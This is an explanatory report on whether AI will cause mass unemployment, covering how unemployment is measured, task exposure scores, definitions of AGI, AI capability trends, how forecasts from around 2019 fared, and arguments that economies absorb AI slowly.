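# Will AI cause mass unemployment? The forecasts of around 2019, the record since GPT-4, and what AGI would change

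## What mass unemployment means, and what AI can do now

Technological unemployment is joblessness caused by machines taking over work that people used to do for pay. Around 2019, many forecasters expected artificial intelligence (AI) far weaker than today's to cause a great deal of it soon. Much of that capability has since arrived without the joblessness they expected. The US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, as Carbonaro reported in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026).

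How much that figure should reassure us depends partly on what it measures and partly on how close current AI is to doing whole jobs rather than parts of them.

### Who counts as unemployed

Every month interviewers from the US Census Bureau contact about 60,000 households and ask what each member aged 16 or over did during one particular week. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the answers to sort people into three groups, which it describes in *How the Government Measures Unemployment*. Anyone who did any paid work that week is employed. Anyone without a job is unemployed if they have actively looked for one in the past four weeks and could start now. Sending out a CV counts as actively looking, but reading job advertisements or taking a training course doesn't. People waiting to be recalled from a temporary layoff also count as unemployed, whether or not they are looking. Everyone else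 is outside the labour force, including students, pensioners, full-time parents, and people who would like a job but have stopped looking.

The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is the employed plus the unemployed. A person who stops looking for work is no longer counted in either number. In a town where 600 people work and 60 are looking for work, the rate is 60/660, or 9.1 percent. If half of the job-seekers give up, the rate falls to 30/630, or 4.8 percent, even though nobody has found work.

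Two other statistics help avoid this false impression of recovery. The participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, falls from 66 to 63 percent in the example. The employment-population ratio, the share of adults who have a job, stays at 60 percent. The Bureau also publishes a broader measure of underused labour, which adds people who want a job and have looked within the past year, and part-timers who want full-time hours. It still excludes a person without a job who last applied for one eighteen months ago.

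### Four outcomes, and the 10 percent mark

Arguments about AI and work often conflate four outcomes that can happen separately. People may lose their jobs and look for new ones, which is unemployment. They may retire early, go back to college or stop looking for work, which is withdrawal from the labour force and can leave the unemployment rate unchanged. They may keep working for lower wages. Or the labour share may shrink, meaning workers receive a smaller part of national income and the owners of capital a larger one.

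Real wages can fall even when unemployment is low. According to Carbonaro, US hourly earnings rose 3.0 percent in the year to November 2026 while inflation ran near 4 percent. Unemployment was low, but an average hour of work bought about one percent less than a year before. These figures don't show that AI caused the loss. Workers' share of national income can also fall while everyone gets a raise. If workers receive 60 percent of national income, and income then grows by 10 percent while total pay grows by 5 percent, their share drops to about 57 percent even if nobody loses a job.

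In this report, mass unemployment means that large numbers of people who want paid work cannot find it for years. The threshold is a sustained unemployment rate of 10 percent or more. With today's US labour force, that would be about 17 million people, compared with 6.9 million in November 2026. Since the Second World War, the US rate has reached 10 percent only around the recessions of 1982–83, 2009 and 2020, and it has never stayed there for a full year, so a rate that did would be hard to explain as an ordinary recession. The threshold is still a convention, and the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. If enough people gave up looking, employment could collapse with the rate at 7 percent, so the rate should be read alongside the employment-population ratio.

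### Tasks, jobs and exposure scores

A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine that can do some of them cannot necessarily do the job. Economists who want to know which jobs AI could affect therefore usually start from O\*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, took 19,265 tasks from 1,016 occupations and gave each a label for its exposure to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The test was whether a model could at least halve the time a worker needs for the task, with no loss of quality. Human annotators applied it, and so, separately, did GPT-4. The labels are:

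- E0: no, it could not.
- E1: yes, with the chatbot alone.
- E2: yes, but only with extra software built around the model.

A schoolteacher makes a good example, because the annotators' instructions cover parts of the job directly. They put software that grades a batch of essays under E2 and in-person demonstrations under E0. Extending the same rules to a simplified teacher with five tasks gives this:

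| Task | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write worksheets | E1 | Drafting text to instructions |
| Translate a letter to parents | E1 | Translation |
| Grade essays against a set standard | E2 | Needs software that takes in the standard and all the essays |
| Demonstrate an experiment to the class | E0 | In person |
| Supervise the playground | E0 | In person |

The main score, β, is the share of E1 tasks plus half the share of E2 tasks. E2 tasks get half weight because the extra software they need requires further investment. If all five tasks count equally, β = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

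That 0.5 means that teachers could do roughly half of their tasks at least twice as fast with AI. It does not mean that half of all teachers will lose their jobs, or that AI can do half of what a teacher does. A school might use the time saved for smaller classes or longer comments on essays, or it might employ fewer teachers, and the score doesn't predict which.

On this measure, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent in occupations with at least half. They acknowledged that the annotators knew language models well but mostly not the occupations, and that on the β measure the annotators' labels matched GPT-4's only about 66 percent of the time. They also acknowledged that most of the analysis fails if jobs involve too much tacit skill to be broken down into tasks.

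The estimates are also dated. The annotators had to imagine a model that could take in 2,000 words of text and knew nothing of the past year. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, treats task-based estimates like these as an upper bound on how far current models could disrupt work. That seems to overrate the estimates, which can bound the effect of the models people had in mind in 2023 but hardly that of later ones.

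### What people mean by AGI

The most dramatic forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people define in quite different ways. For employment, the most important differences are whether a machine must be able to do physical work to count as AGI, and whether it must be cheaper than a person.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition includes nothing about cost or physical work. A system without a body might meet it if desk work made up most of the economic value.

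Surveys of AI researchers have used a stricter standard. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines *high-level machine intelligence* as the point when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition covers plumbing as well as tax law and includes cost, but respondents had to judge only whether such machines were feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them. An earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also asked about the *full automation of labor*, the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply. Researchers have given even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 but of full automation only by 2116, according to figures Aguilera Briones cites in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). The 69-year gap between answers to such similar questions is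 a good reason to check the wording before comparing forecasts.

Other definitions require only mental ability. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework of 2023 grades systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range. Physical ability makes a system more general but is not required, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that DeepMind's researchers never justified leaving out physical tasks, and that ranking mental work above manual work is a value judgement. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set the bar at the cognitive range of a well-educated adult, tested in ten areas such as reasoning and memory. They gave GPT-4 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. They also leave out motor skills and warn that the score does not directly predict automation. *Measuring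 Progress Toward AGI*, a newer DeepMind scheme from Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), likewise separates its cognitive tests from the workplace trials that could predict economic effects. Microsoft and OpenAI instead tied the term to a figure of $100 billion, according to leaked documents recounted in *Pathways to AGI* (2026).

Cost and the ability to do physical work can each determine whether AI replaces workers. A machine that matches an accountant but costs three times the salary displaces no accountants, and a very cheap one that cannot lift a patient leaves much of nursing to people. From here on, AGI means AI that can do essentially all the economically valuable work that people do, including manual work. This definition doesn't specify what AGI would cost, and some of the arguments about jobs depend on that.

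In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions, while by others current systems still lack essential abilities. AGI has not arrived under the all-work definition.

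### From GPT-2 to the agents of late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, continued whatever text a user gave it, often fluently, but the result was seldom useful. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could summarise documents, draft letters and write short programs on request. Developers have since turned such models into agents, which use software tools and work through many steps without a person guiding each one.

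METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks this progress with a measure called the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have AI agents attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

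GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, according to a METR figure relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR researcher Cotra gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026), and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

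These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Succeeding half the time is a low standard for an employee, and at 80 percent reliability GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6 the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of the tasks and found that those that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. None of this casts doubt on the upward trend. METR's latest tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), show capabilities rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Agents now often finish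 software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Progress extends well beyond software. OpenAI's GDPval test uses work tasks from 44 occupations, written and graded by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Tawil reports that on 220 of these tasks, expert judges rated the output of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as good as or better than a human professional's 83 percent of the time. VentureBeat reported in *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) that in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem. In 2023 Eloundou and colleagues had found that occupations relying on science and critical thinking were among the less exposed to AI.

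AI models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is partly because of how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to a decision such as which line of research to pursue, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was right.

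## What was forecast around 2019, and how it turned out

Forecasts about AI and work from the late 2010s were of three kinds. Some researchers estimated when AI would be able to do a particular task, such as driving a truck. Others estimated how much paid work machines could feasibly take over. A smaller group, which included more investors and politicians, predicted what would happen to jobs. A forecaster could easily be right about when AI would be able to drive a truck and wrong about what would happen to truckers' jobs, so each kind of forecast needs its own test.

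### What AI would be able to do

The best-known dates come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues in May and June 2016. It asked when machines would match people at everything and when they would reach 32 narrower milestones, each with a written definition. The dates below are the years by which the respondents collectively gave a 50% chance of success. A run of late milestones would refute such a forecast, but a single one arriving a few years late would not.

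| Milestone | Even odds by | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker | 2022 | Missed |
| Translate most texts in popular languages about as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Met |
| Write simple algorithms in Python, such as a sorting routine | 2024 | Met early |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, with an unspecialised robot | 2024 | Missed |
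| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks and passes plagiarism checks | 2026 | Met about three years early |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Not yet due; driverless trucks work a few routes |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | Met about 25 years early |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which to prove | 2059 | Proving them: met. Choosing them: doubtful |

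The researchers were too optimistic about how soon robots would do manual tasks, and far too pessimistic about mathematics. They expected a robot to fold shirts as fast as a shop worker 28 years before a machine could match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition, but machines reached the Putnam milestone first. Their dates for writing and simple programming were good, if anything late.

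Some of the milestones were also more modest than they sounded in the headlines. "Translation by 2024" meant translating as well as someone who speaks both languages but has never worked as a translator, so the forecast could come true without any professional translator losing work.

Three years later, a partly overlapping team repeated the exercise for *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). They surveyed 296 researchers, most of them in September and October 2019, some months after OpenAI released GPT-2. The forecast date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller was 2034, earlier than the 2049 in the original analysis of the 2016 answers or the 2059 in the figures that Zhang and colleagues use for comparison. The date for human-level AI, meaning machines that do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do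 them, hardly changed. It was 2060, against 2058 for the 2016 group, who had answered a stricter question. Among 49 people who took both surveys, it moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few respondents that could be chance.

In late 2019, the typical AI researcher had noticed that machines were getting better at language but did not think this brought the automation of most work much closer. The wording of the question also greatly affected their answers. Zhang and colleagues asked some researchers for the year in which the probability would reach a given level, and others for the probability by a given year. The first group gave much shorter timelines.

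### How much work machines could take over

For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 what percentage of human tasks AI could feasibly do, counting every distinct task that anyone is paid for. The median answers were 21.5 percent in 2018, 40 percent by 2023 and 60 percent by 2028.

The 2023 figure looks too high, though nobody can check it exactly because nobody keeps a count of all paid tasks and which of them AI could do. Eloundou and colleagues, who had access to GPT-4 that year, counted a task as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes. Even by this easier test, they found that only 19 percent of workers were in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed. The forecast of 60 percent for 2028 looks more likely to be right, at least for desk work, because expert judges now often rate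 AI output as equal to a professional's. Whether it holds for all work will probably depend on how much manual work AI can do by then.

In 2018, before GPT-2 existed and when US unemployment was about 4 percent, the typical respondent believed that AI could already take over a fifth of all paid tasks. Respondents may have overrated the AI of the day. If they didn't, then feasible automation on that scale had left overall employment intact, and there was no reason to read 40 or 60 percent as a forecast of joblessness. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that their design supported no conclusion about economic impact, and that the answers varied too widely to be of much quantitative use. The median respondent also gave a 50 percent chance that AI systems could do 90 percent of human tasks by 2043, 17 years earlier than the researchers in Zhang's survey gave for almost the same milestone.

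In *The Future of Employment*, the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013) put 47 percent of US employment at high risk of computerisation. This was the most famous figure of the period, and journalists and politicians were still quoting it in 2019, often as a prediction that half of all jobs would vanish.

They started from 702 occupations in O\*NET, the same database of tasks that Eloundou and colleagues would later use. With a group of machine-learning researchers they picked 70 occupations about which they felt confident and gave each a 1 or a 0. A 1 meant that state-of-the-art equipment could do every task in the job, provided enough data were available. Next they described all 702 occupations by nine O\*NET ratings, chosen to capture what machines did badly:

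- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces.
- **Creative intelligence:** originality and knowledge of fine arts.
- **Social intelligence:** social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others.

A statistical model then learned from the 70 marked jobs how the ratings went with the marks. For every occupation it produced a score *f*, which a standard formula turns into a probability:

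P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 0.85 gives 0.70. Finally, Frey and Osborne set cutoffs at probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and added up the people employed in each group in 2010. The high-risk group made up 47 percent of employment, the middle group 19 percent and the low-risk group 33 percent.

The 47 percent is therefore the share of workers in occupations that scored above a cutoff, so a small difference in score can decide whether a whole occupation is counted. It includes all roofers' helpers, whose occupation scored 0.72, but no maids or housekeeping cleaners, whose occupation scored 0.69.

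A deeper weakness of the 70 marks is that Frey and Osborne's test of their model could not show whether the marks were correct. They trained the model on half of the marks and tested it on the other half, where it ranked an automatable job above a non-automatable one about nine times in ten. This shows that the experts' judgements were consistent with the nine ratings, but the model's only information about automation came from those same experts.

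Their timeframe was "perhaps a decade or two", which means 2023 to 2033. They said they were not trying to forecast how the mix of occupations would change, and had considered only which existing jobs machines could replace. But they also wrote that computers were likely to substitute for most workers in transport and logistics and for the bulk of office support staff, so readers had some reason to take this as a forecast of job losses.

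The list of safe jobs has proved the least accurate part of the forecasts. Frey and Osborne thought it unlikely that machines would take over highly creative occupations "in the next decades", and gave the difficulty of making a subtle joke as an example. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) reprints their risk scores, which were 0.04 for writers, 0.05 for mathematicians, 0.06 for editors and 0.18 for public relations specialists. These are now among the occupations where chatbots are most useful. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment by Gorenz and Schwarz in which people found ChatGPT 3.5's jokes at least as funny as those written by people. Frey and Osborne do deserve credit for writing that even software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable", a remark that few people quoted.

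Broady and colleagues argue that technology has since narrowed or removed all three barriers. They make a good case for creative and social work. For manual work, they rely largely on demonstrations, such as a four-legged robot that plays badminton. These fall far short of showing that a robot could clean forty different hotel rooms in a day.

By 2019 several institutions had produced lower estimates. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, based its estimates on workers' reports of their own tasks, whereas Frey and Osborne had treated everyone in an occupation alike. Its *Employment Outlook 2019* estimated that 14 percent of existing jobs could disappear through automation in 15 to 20 years, and that another 32 percent were likely to change radically. According to Hyee, the equivalent of the 14 percent figure for the United States was 10 percent, compared with Frey and Osborne's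 47 percent.

In January 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *Automation and Artificial Intelligence* (Muro, Maxim and Whiton, 2019), which used task data from the consultancy McKinsey to look ahead to 2030. It estimated that 25 percent of US employment was in jobs where machines could potentially do more than 70 percent of the current tasks. Muro, Maxim and Whiton expected "neither apocalypse nor utopia". Jobs that machines could do in full made up only half of one percent of the workforce, or 740,000 jobs, as IndustryWeek reported in *The Effect of AI Across the US and How to Adjust*. That is the closest figure to compare with Frey and Osborne's estimate, since their experts had also considered whether machines could do every task in a job. Frey and Osborne's estimate was more than ninety times as high. Part of the reason for the gap is that people who go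 through a job task by task nearly always find something a machine can't do.

The January report also found that less educated workers would be the most affected. Machines could potentially do 55 percent of the tasks in jobs that need less than a bachelor's degree, and 24 percent in jobs that need one. Ten months later, the same three researchers looked at AI in particular. *What jobs are affected by AI* (Muro, Whiton and Maxim, 2019) found that white-collar and better-educated workers were among the most exposed, so their earlier finding that better-paid workers would mostly be all right did not hold for AI. Kearns (2019) reported the new finding at the time in *Watch Out Finance, Business, Tech Workers. Artificial Intelligence Is Coming*.

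The new evidence came from *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (Webb 2019), by Michael Webb, then a graduate student at Stanford. Webb compared the text of patents with descriptions of what people do at work to see which jobs a technology was aimed at. He first tested the method on earlier technologies and found that employment and wages had fallen in occupations highly exposed to software and to industrial robots. When he applied it to AI patents, he found that the exposed occupations were high-skilled ones. He estimated that if AI replaced labour in the long run as the earlier technologies had, the gap between high and low earners would shrink, though the top 1 percent would be unaffected.

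Webb set no deadline for his wage forecast, so it can't yet be proved wrong. He and the November report seem to have been much more accurate about which workers AI would reach first than Frey and Osborne or the January report. Tomlinson and colleagues analysed 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from 2024 and found that the occupations whose tasks best matched the conversations were in writing, editing, programming, sales and customer service.

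### How the risk scores held up

Automation risk scores can fail to predict how many jobs will be lost and still predict which occupations will do worse than others. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) tested the agency's own estimates by tracking employment in 38 occupations across 21 countries from 2012, when the task data had been collected, to 2019. Employment grew by 6 percent on average in the riskier half of the occupations and by 18 percent in the safer half. Employment grew in nearly every country, and countries with more at-risk jobs did no worse than the rest.

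So the ranking was informative, at least on average, but there were large exceptions. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, at 50 percent, yet their employment grew faster than that of any other group except computing professionals. The period also began in the aftermath of the financial crisis, when employment had yet to recover from large losses.

About three-quarters of low-educated workers were in the half of occupations at greater risk of automation in 2012, yet their employment rate kept up with everyone else's. The OECD attributes this largely to a fall in the number of low-educated workers, as better-educated young workers replaced older ones. That kind of adjustment takes decades, so it would offer little protection against a technology that changed the demand for labour in two or three years.

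The closest test of Frey and Osborne's scores for the years when generative AI arrived is a paper by Broady and colleagues, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published in July 2026. They took the 80 occupations that Tomlinson and colleagues had listed as the most and least suited to Copilot, found Frey and Osborne scores for 70 of them, and followed US employment and pay from 2019 to 2024. The medians in the table come from their figures for each occupation.

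| Frey and Osborne's risk group | Occupations | Employment, average change | Employment, median change | Wages, average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 and above) | 36 | −3% | −3.5% | +26% |
| Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | 18 | −6% | −7.5% | +21% |
| Low (below 0.3) | 16 | +8% | +0.5% | +22% |

On average, employment grew in the low-risk group and shrank in the other two, which seems to give Frey and Osborne some support. But the averages count every occupation equally, however few people it employs, so a few unusual ones have a large influence. In the high-risk group, employment of fashion and other models rose by 131 percent, and without them the average would be about −6 percent. In the low-risk group, employment of prosthodontists, a tiny group of specialist dentists, rose by 55 percent, and leaving them out cuts the average from 8 to 5 percent. The medians of the low-risk and high-risk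 groups differ by only about four percentage points, and the moderate-risk group did worst by both mean and median.

The pandemic makes the comparison even harder to interpret, because 2019 was the last year before it. In 2020, employment fell by 9.5 percent in the occupations least suited to Copilot, which are mostly manual, and by 4.2 percent in those best suited to it, many of which people can do from home. Frey and Osborne's high-risk list includes bellhops, passenger attendants and restaurant hosts, whose work depends on people travelling and eating out. A weak result for that group in 2024 could reflect a slow recovery from the lockdowns as easily as automation. Broady and colleagues say their figures are descriptive and do not show that AI or automation caused the changes.

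Automation could explain some individual results, but others have no obvious explanation. Telemarketers lost 51 percent of their jobs, switchboard operators 47 percent and proofreaders 33 percent. All three occupations were considered high-risk, and software can plausibly do the work. Roofers' helpers lost 42 percent while roofers gained 5 percent, a difference that automation doesn't explain. Interpreters and translators, whose work overlapped more with Copilot's than that of any other occupation among the 70, lost 9 percent. Mathematicians, who were expected to be safe, lost 16 percent.

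The same occupations show no sign of a collapse in employment when sorted by how useful AI is in them. Employment in the group best suited to Copilot rose by 4 percent over the five years, to 8.6 million, though it dipped slightly in 2024. Employment in the least suited group fell by about 1 percent. The wage figures are not adjusted for inflation, and US consumer prices rose by about 23 percent over the same period, so real pay in the moderate- and low-risk groups roughly stood still. The data also stop in 2024, before AI agents could work for hours on their own.

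### What would happen to jobs

Those who predicted heavy job losses gave longer deadlines than people tend to remember. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who used to run Google's business in China, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in January 2019 that AI would displace about 40 percent of the world's jobs in 15 years, or by 2034. Andrew Yang, who ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination promising every adult $1,000 a month, warned that one in three American workers was at risk of losing their job to new technology within 12 years, or by about 2031.

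Neither deadline has passed. US unemployment is 4.0 percent, and the figures show no sign yet of job losses on that scale, but displacement may not happen at a steady pace, and workers whom AI displaces may soon find other jobs. Yang's forecast is even harder to judge because it uses the phrase "at risk". He had made a more testable forecast in February 2018, when he told the *New York Times* that self-driving vehicles would put a million truck drivers out of work in just a few years. That forecast was wrong, as was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 expectation that AI would make it pointless to train radiologists.

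Prominent institutions disagreed with Lee and Yang. In its *World Development Report 2019*, on the changing nature of work, the World Bank judged the fear of robots wiping out jobs overall to be largely unfounded. The OECD (2019) agreed, writing in the summary of its 2019 outlook that "a sharp decline in overall employment seems unlikely". David Autor, David Mindell and Elisabeth Reynolds went further in the September 2019 report of MIT's Task Force on the Work of the Future. They worried about the quality of jobs rather than the number, and wrote that rich countries would have more vacancies than workers to fill them over the next two decades because their populations were ageing.

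In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020), Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson looked for signs that an automation revolution had already started, using 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. The features that made a job easy to automate were the same in 2019 as in 1999, and growing automation in a job did not predict a change in its pay or employment. They concluded that workers would have little to fear even if a revolution did come. The evidence is too limited to support that conclusion. Scholl and Hanson found only ordinary automation in those twenty years, which reveals little about the effects of machines that can write, program and reason.

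The sceptics have been right about overall employment so far. Their forecasts were also easier to get right, since anyone who assumed that next year would resemble this one would have predicted no collapse. The MIT forecast runs to 2039, and the forecasters did not have current AI in mind.

It is hard to find written predictions from around 2019, in AI safety circles or elsewhere, that a system as capable as GPT-4 would disrupt work almost at once, despite the belief that everyone expected this. Gruetzemacher and colleagues come close. They wrote for people concerned with advanced AI, defined "transformative" AI as the kind that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, and advised readers to expect a transformative impact by the end of the decade. But their respondents were estimating when automation would be technically feasible, and the median date for half of all tasks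 was 2028. Forecasts of very rapid disruption, such as the warning about entry-level office jobs from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, mostly date from 2025 or later.

Recollections of what colleagues used to say may be accurate, but they rarely include a date or a number, and hindsight makes them more definite. Surveys from the time are evidence against them. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write a good school essay within ten years, but thought it would take about 122 years before machines could do every job. Many of them presumably expected some disruption in between, but they did not expect AI's ability to write essays to cause it.

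## The view that economies absorb AI slowly and keep creating work

Most predictions of heavy job losses were based on what machines would be able to do. Critics think this was the mistake, because a great deal has to happen after a machine becomes able to do some work before a person loses a job. They conclude that even very capable AI will not cause mass unemployment.

The best-known advocates of this view are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, who set out the case in a 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology". They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. The economist Robin Hanson and the journalist Timothy B. Lee hold similar views, as do many labour economists. Malone, Rus and Laubacher (2020), at MIT, judged mass unemployment unlikely because new industries would create more jobs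 than AI destroyed.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that they would expect slow effects even if AI capabilities kept advancing rapidly, so a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their thesis. In July 2026 Narayanan told a conference that language models seemed nowhere near the great creative leaps of human science, though he allowed for a few counterexamples in narrow fields, but his forecast about jobs doesn't depend on that judgement.

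### Firms take decades to reorganise

In that talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan described four stages in AI's path from the laboratory to the economy. First, developers make a model more capable, and then companies build products around it, such as coding agents. Next, people begin to use the products. Finally, organisations, training and laws change to suit the technology. He thinks this last stage takes decades and has barely begun, even in software engineering.

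His main example is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through gears and belts. When electric power became available in the 1880s, owners replaced the steam engine but changed nothing else, and gained little. The big gains came in the 1920s, after firms had given machines their own motors and rearranged the factory around the order of the work. They also had to change how they trained, hired and fired people. Narayanan expects AI agents to disappoint in the same way if firms treat them as drop-in replacements for workers.

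Computers took a long time too. The microprocessor went on sale in 1971, but US productivity growth didn't pick up until around 1995. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, Hanson classes steam, electricity and personal computers as general-purpose technologies (the "GPT" of his title). Each needed new processes and equipment around it before it brought its benefits. He advises anyone watching for a huge effect from AI to track economic growth and workforce participation.

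Early figures on AI use fit this pattern. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours, according to a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite and Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* reproduces. The survey predates agents that can work for hours on their own.

Unreliability is another reason for firms to adopt AI slowly. Narayanan points out that an agent with a 70 percent success rate might always succeed on the same 70 percent of tasks, or might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten. A firm could let the first agent do those tasks unchecked, but it would have to check everything the second one did. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

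Slow adoption of AI would limit unemployment because retirements could absorb many of the job losses. If a working life lasts forty years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year. Suppose AI takes over half of today's jobs in thirty years, or about 1.7 percent a year. Employers could make most of the cuts by not replacing people who retire. Young people would have to find other kinds of work, but few people in mid-career would be dismissed. If the same change took five years, it would remove 10 percent of jobs a year, four times the rate of retirement.

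Earlier technologies give good reason to expect a lag, but a handful of cases is poor evidence that it will last forty years. Electrification required new buildings and machinery, whereas AI reaches firms through computers they already own. Hanson quotes the researcher Andrew McAfee, who expects generative AI to spread faster for this reason and because people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that many firms have still found it hard to get value from AI. But a new company designed around AI has no old workflow to reorganise, and it could take customers from established firms that do have one.

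### Cheaper output can mean more jobs

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work before AI. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, delivering it and taking responsibility for it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, call the whole process the "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" and argue that AI reduces only the middle part, execution. If AI did the writing and debugging instantly, an engineer could produce 50 percent more in the same hours, because 1 ÷ ⅔ = 1.5.

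Firms would then need a third fewer engineers if customers bought the same amount of software as before, but software would also be cheaper, so they might buy more. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen 2019) works out the effect for a competitive industry, where prices fall in step with costs. Let output per worker rise by a factor *p*, and let *e* be the demand elasticity, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent.

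1. The price falls to 1/*p* of what it was.
2. Purchases rise by a factor of *p*^*e*.
3. Each unit now takes only 1/*p* as much labour.
4. Employment therefore changes by a factor of *p*^*e* × 1/*p* = *p*^(*e*−1).

For a 50 percent productivity gain, *p* = 1.5, and the result depends entirely on *e*:

| Demand elasticity | Purchases | Labour per unit | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +22% | −33% | −18% |
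| 1.0 | +50% | −33% | no change |
| 1.5 | +84% | −33% | +22% |

Rising productivity can add jobs in an industry at one time and cut them at another. Bessen found that output per worker in US cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment more than tripled. Later, the industry that wove cotton and synthetic cloth shrank from over 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports.

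Bessen's explanation is that people have many possible uses for cloth and value some more than others. When cloth is expensive, they buy a set of clothes and little else. As it gets cheaper, they buy more clothes, and then curtains. Once they have most of what they want, further price cuts sell little extra cloth, so each improvement in productivity destroys jobs. Steel and cars followed the same pattern.

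Narayanan and Kapoor believe software is still at the early stage. They say the amount of software has grown a millionfold and shows no sign of reaching a limit, whereas mechanisation eliminated most farm jobs because people can eat only so much.

The loss of farm jobs did not cause permanent mass unemployment either. People who spent less on food had more to spend on other things, and other industries hired. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* puts real income per US worker at about 25 times its late eighteenth-century level, with labour still receiving about two-thirds of national income. Displaced workers did not always share in these gains. Tawil gives the example of early nineteenth-century hand-weavers, whose pay and employment collapsed after the mechanised loom spread. Bessen concludes in *Automation and Jobs* (2019) that automation might not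 cause mass unemployment but may force workers into disruptive moves to new industries.

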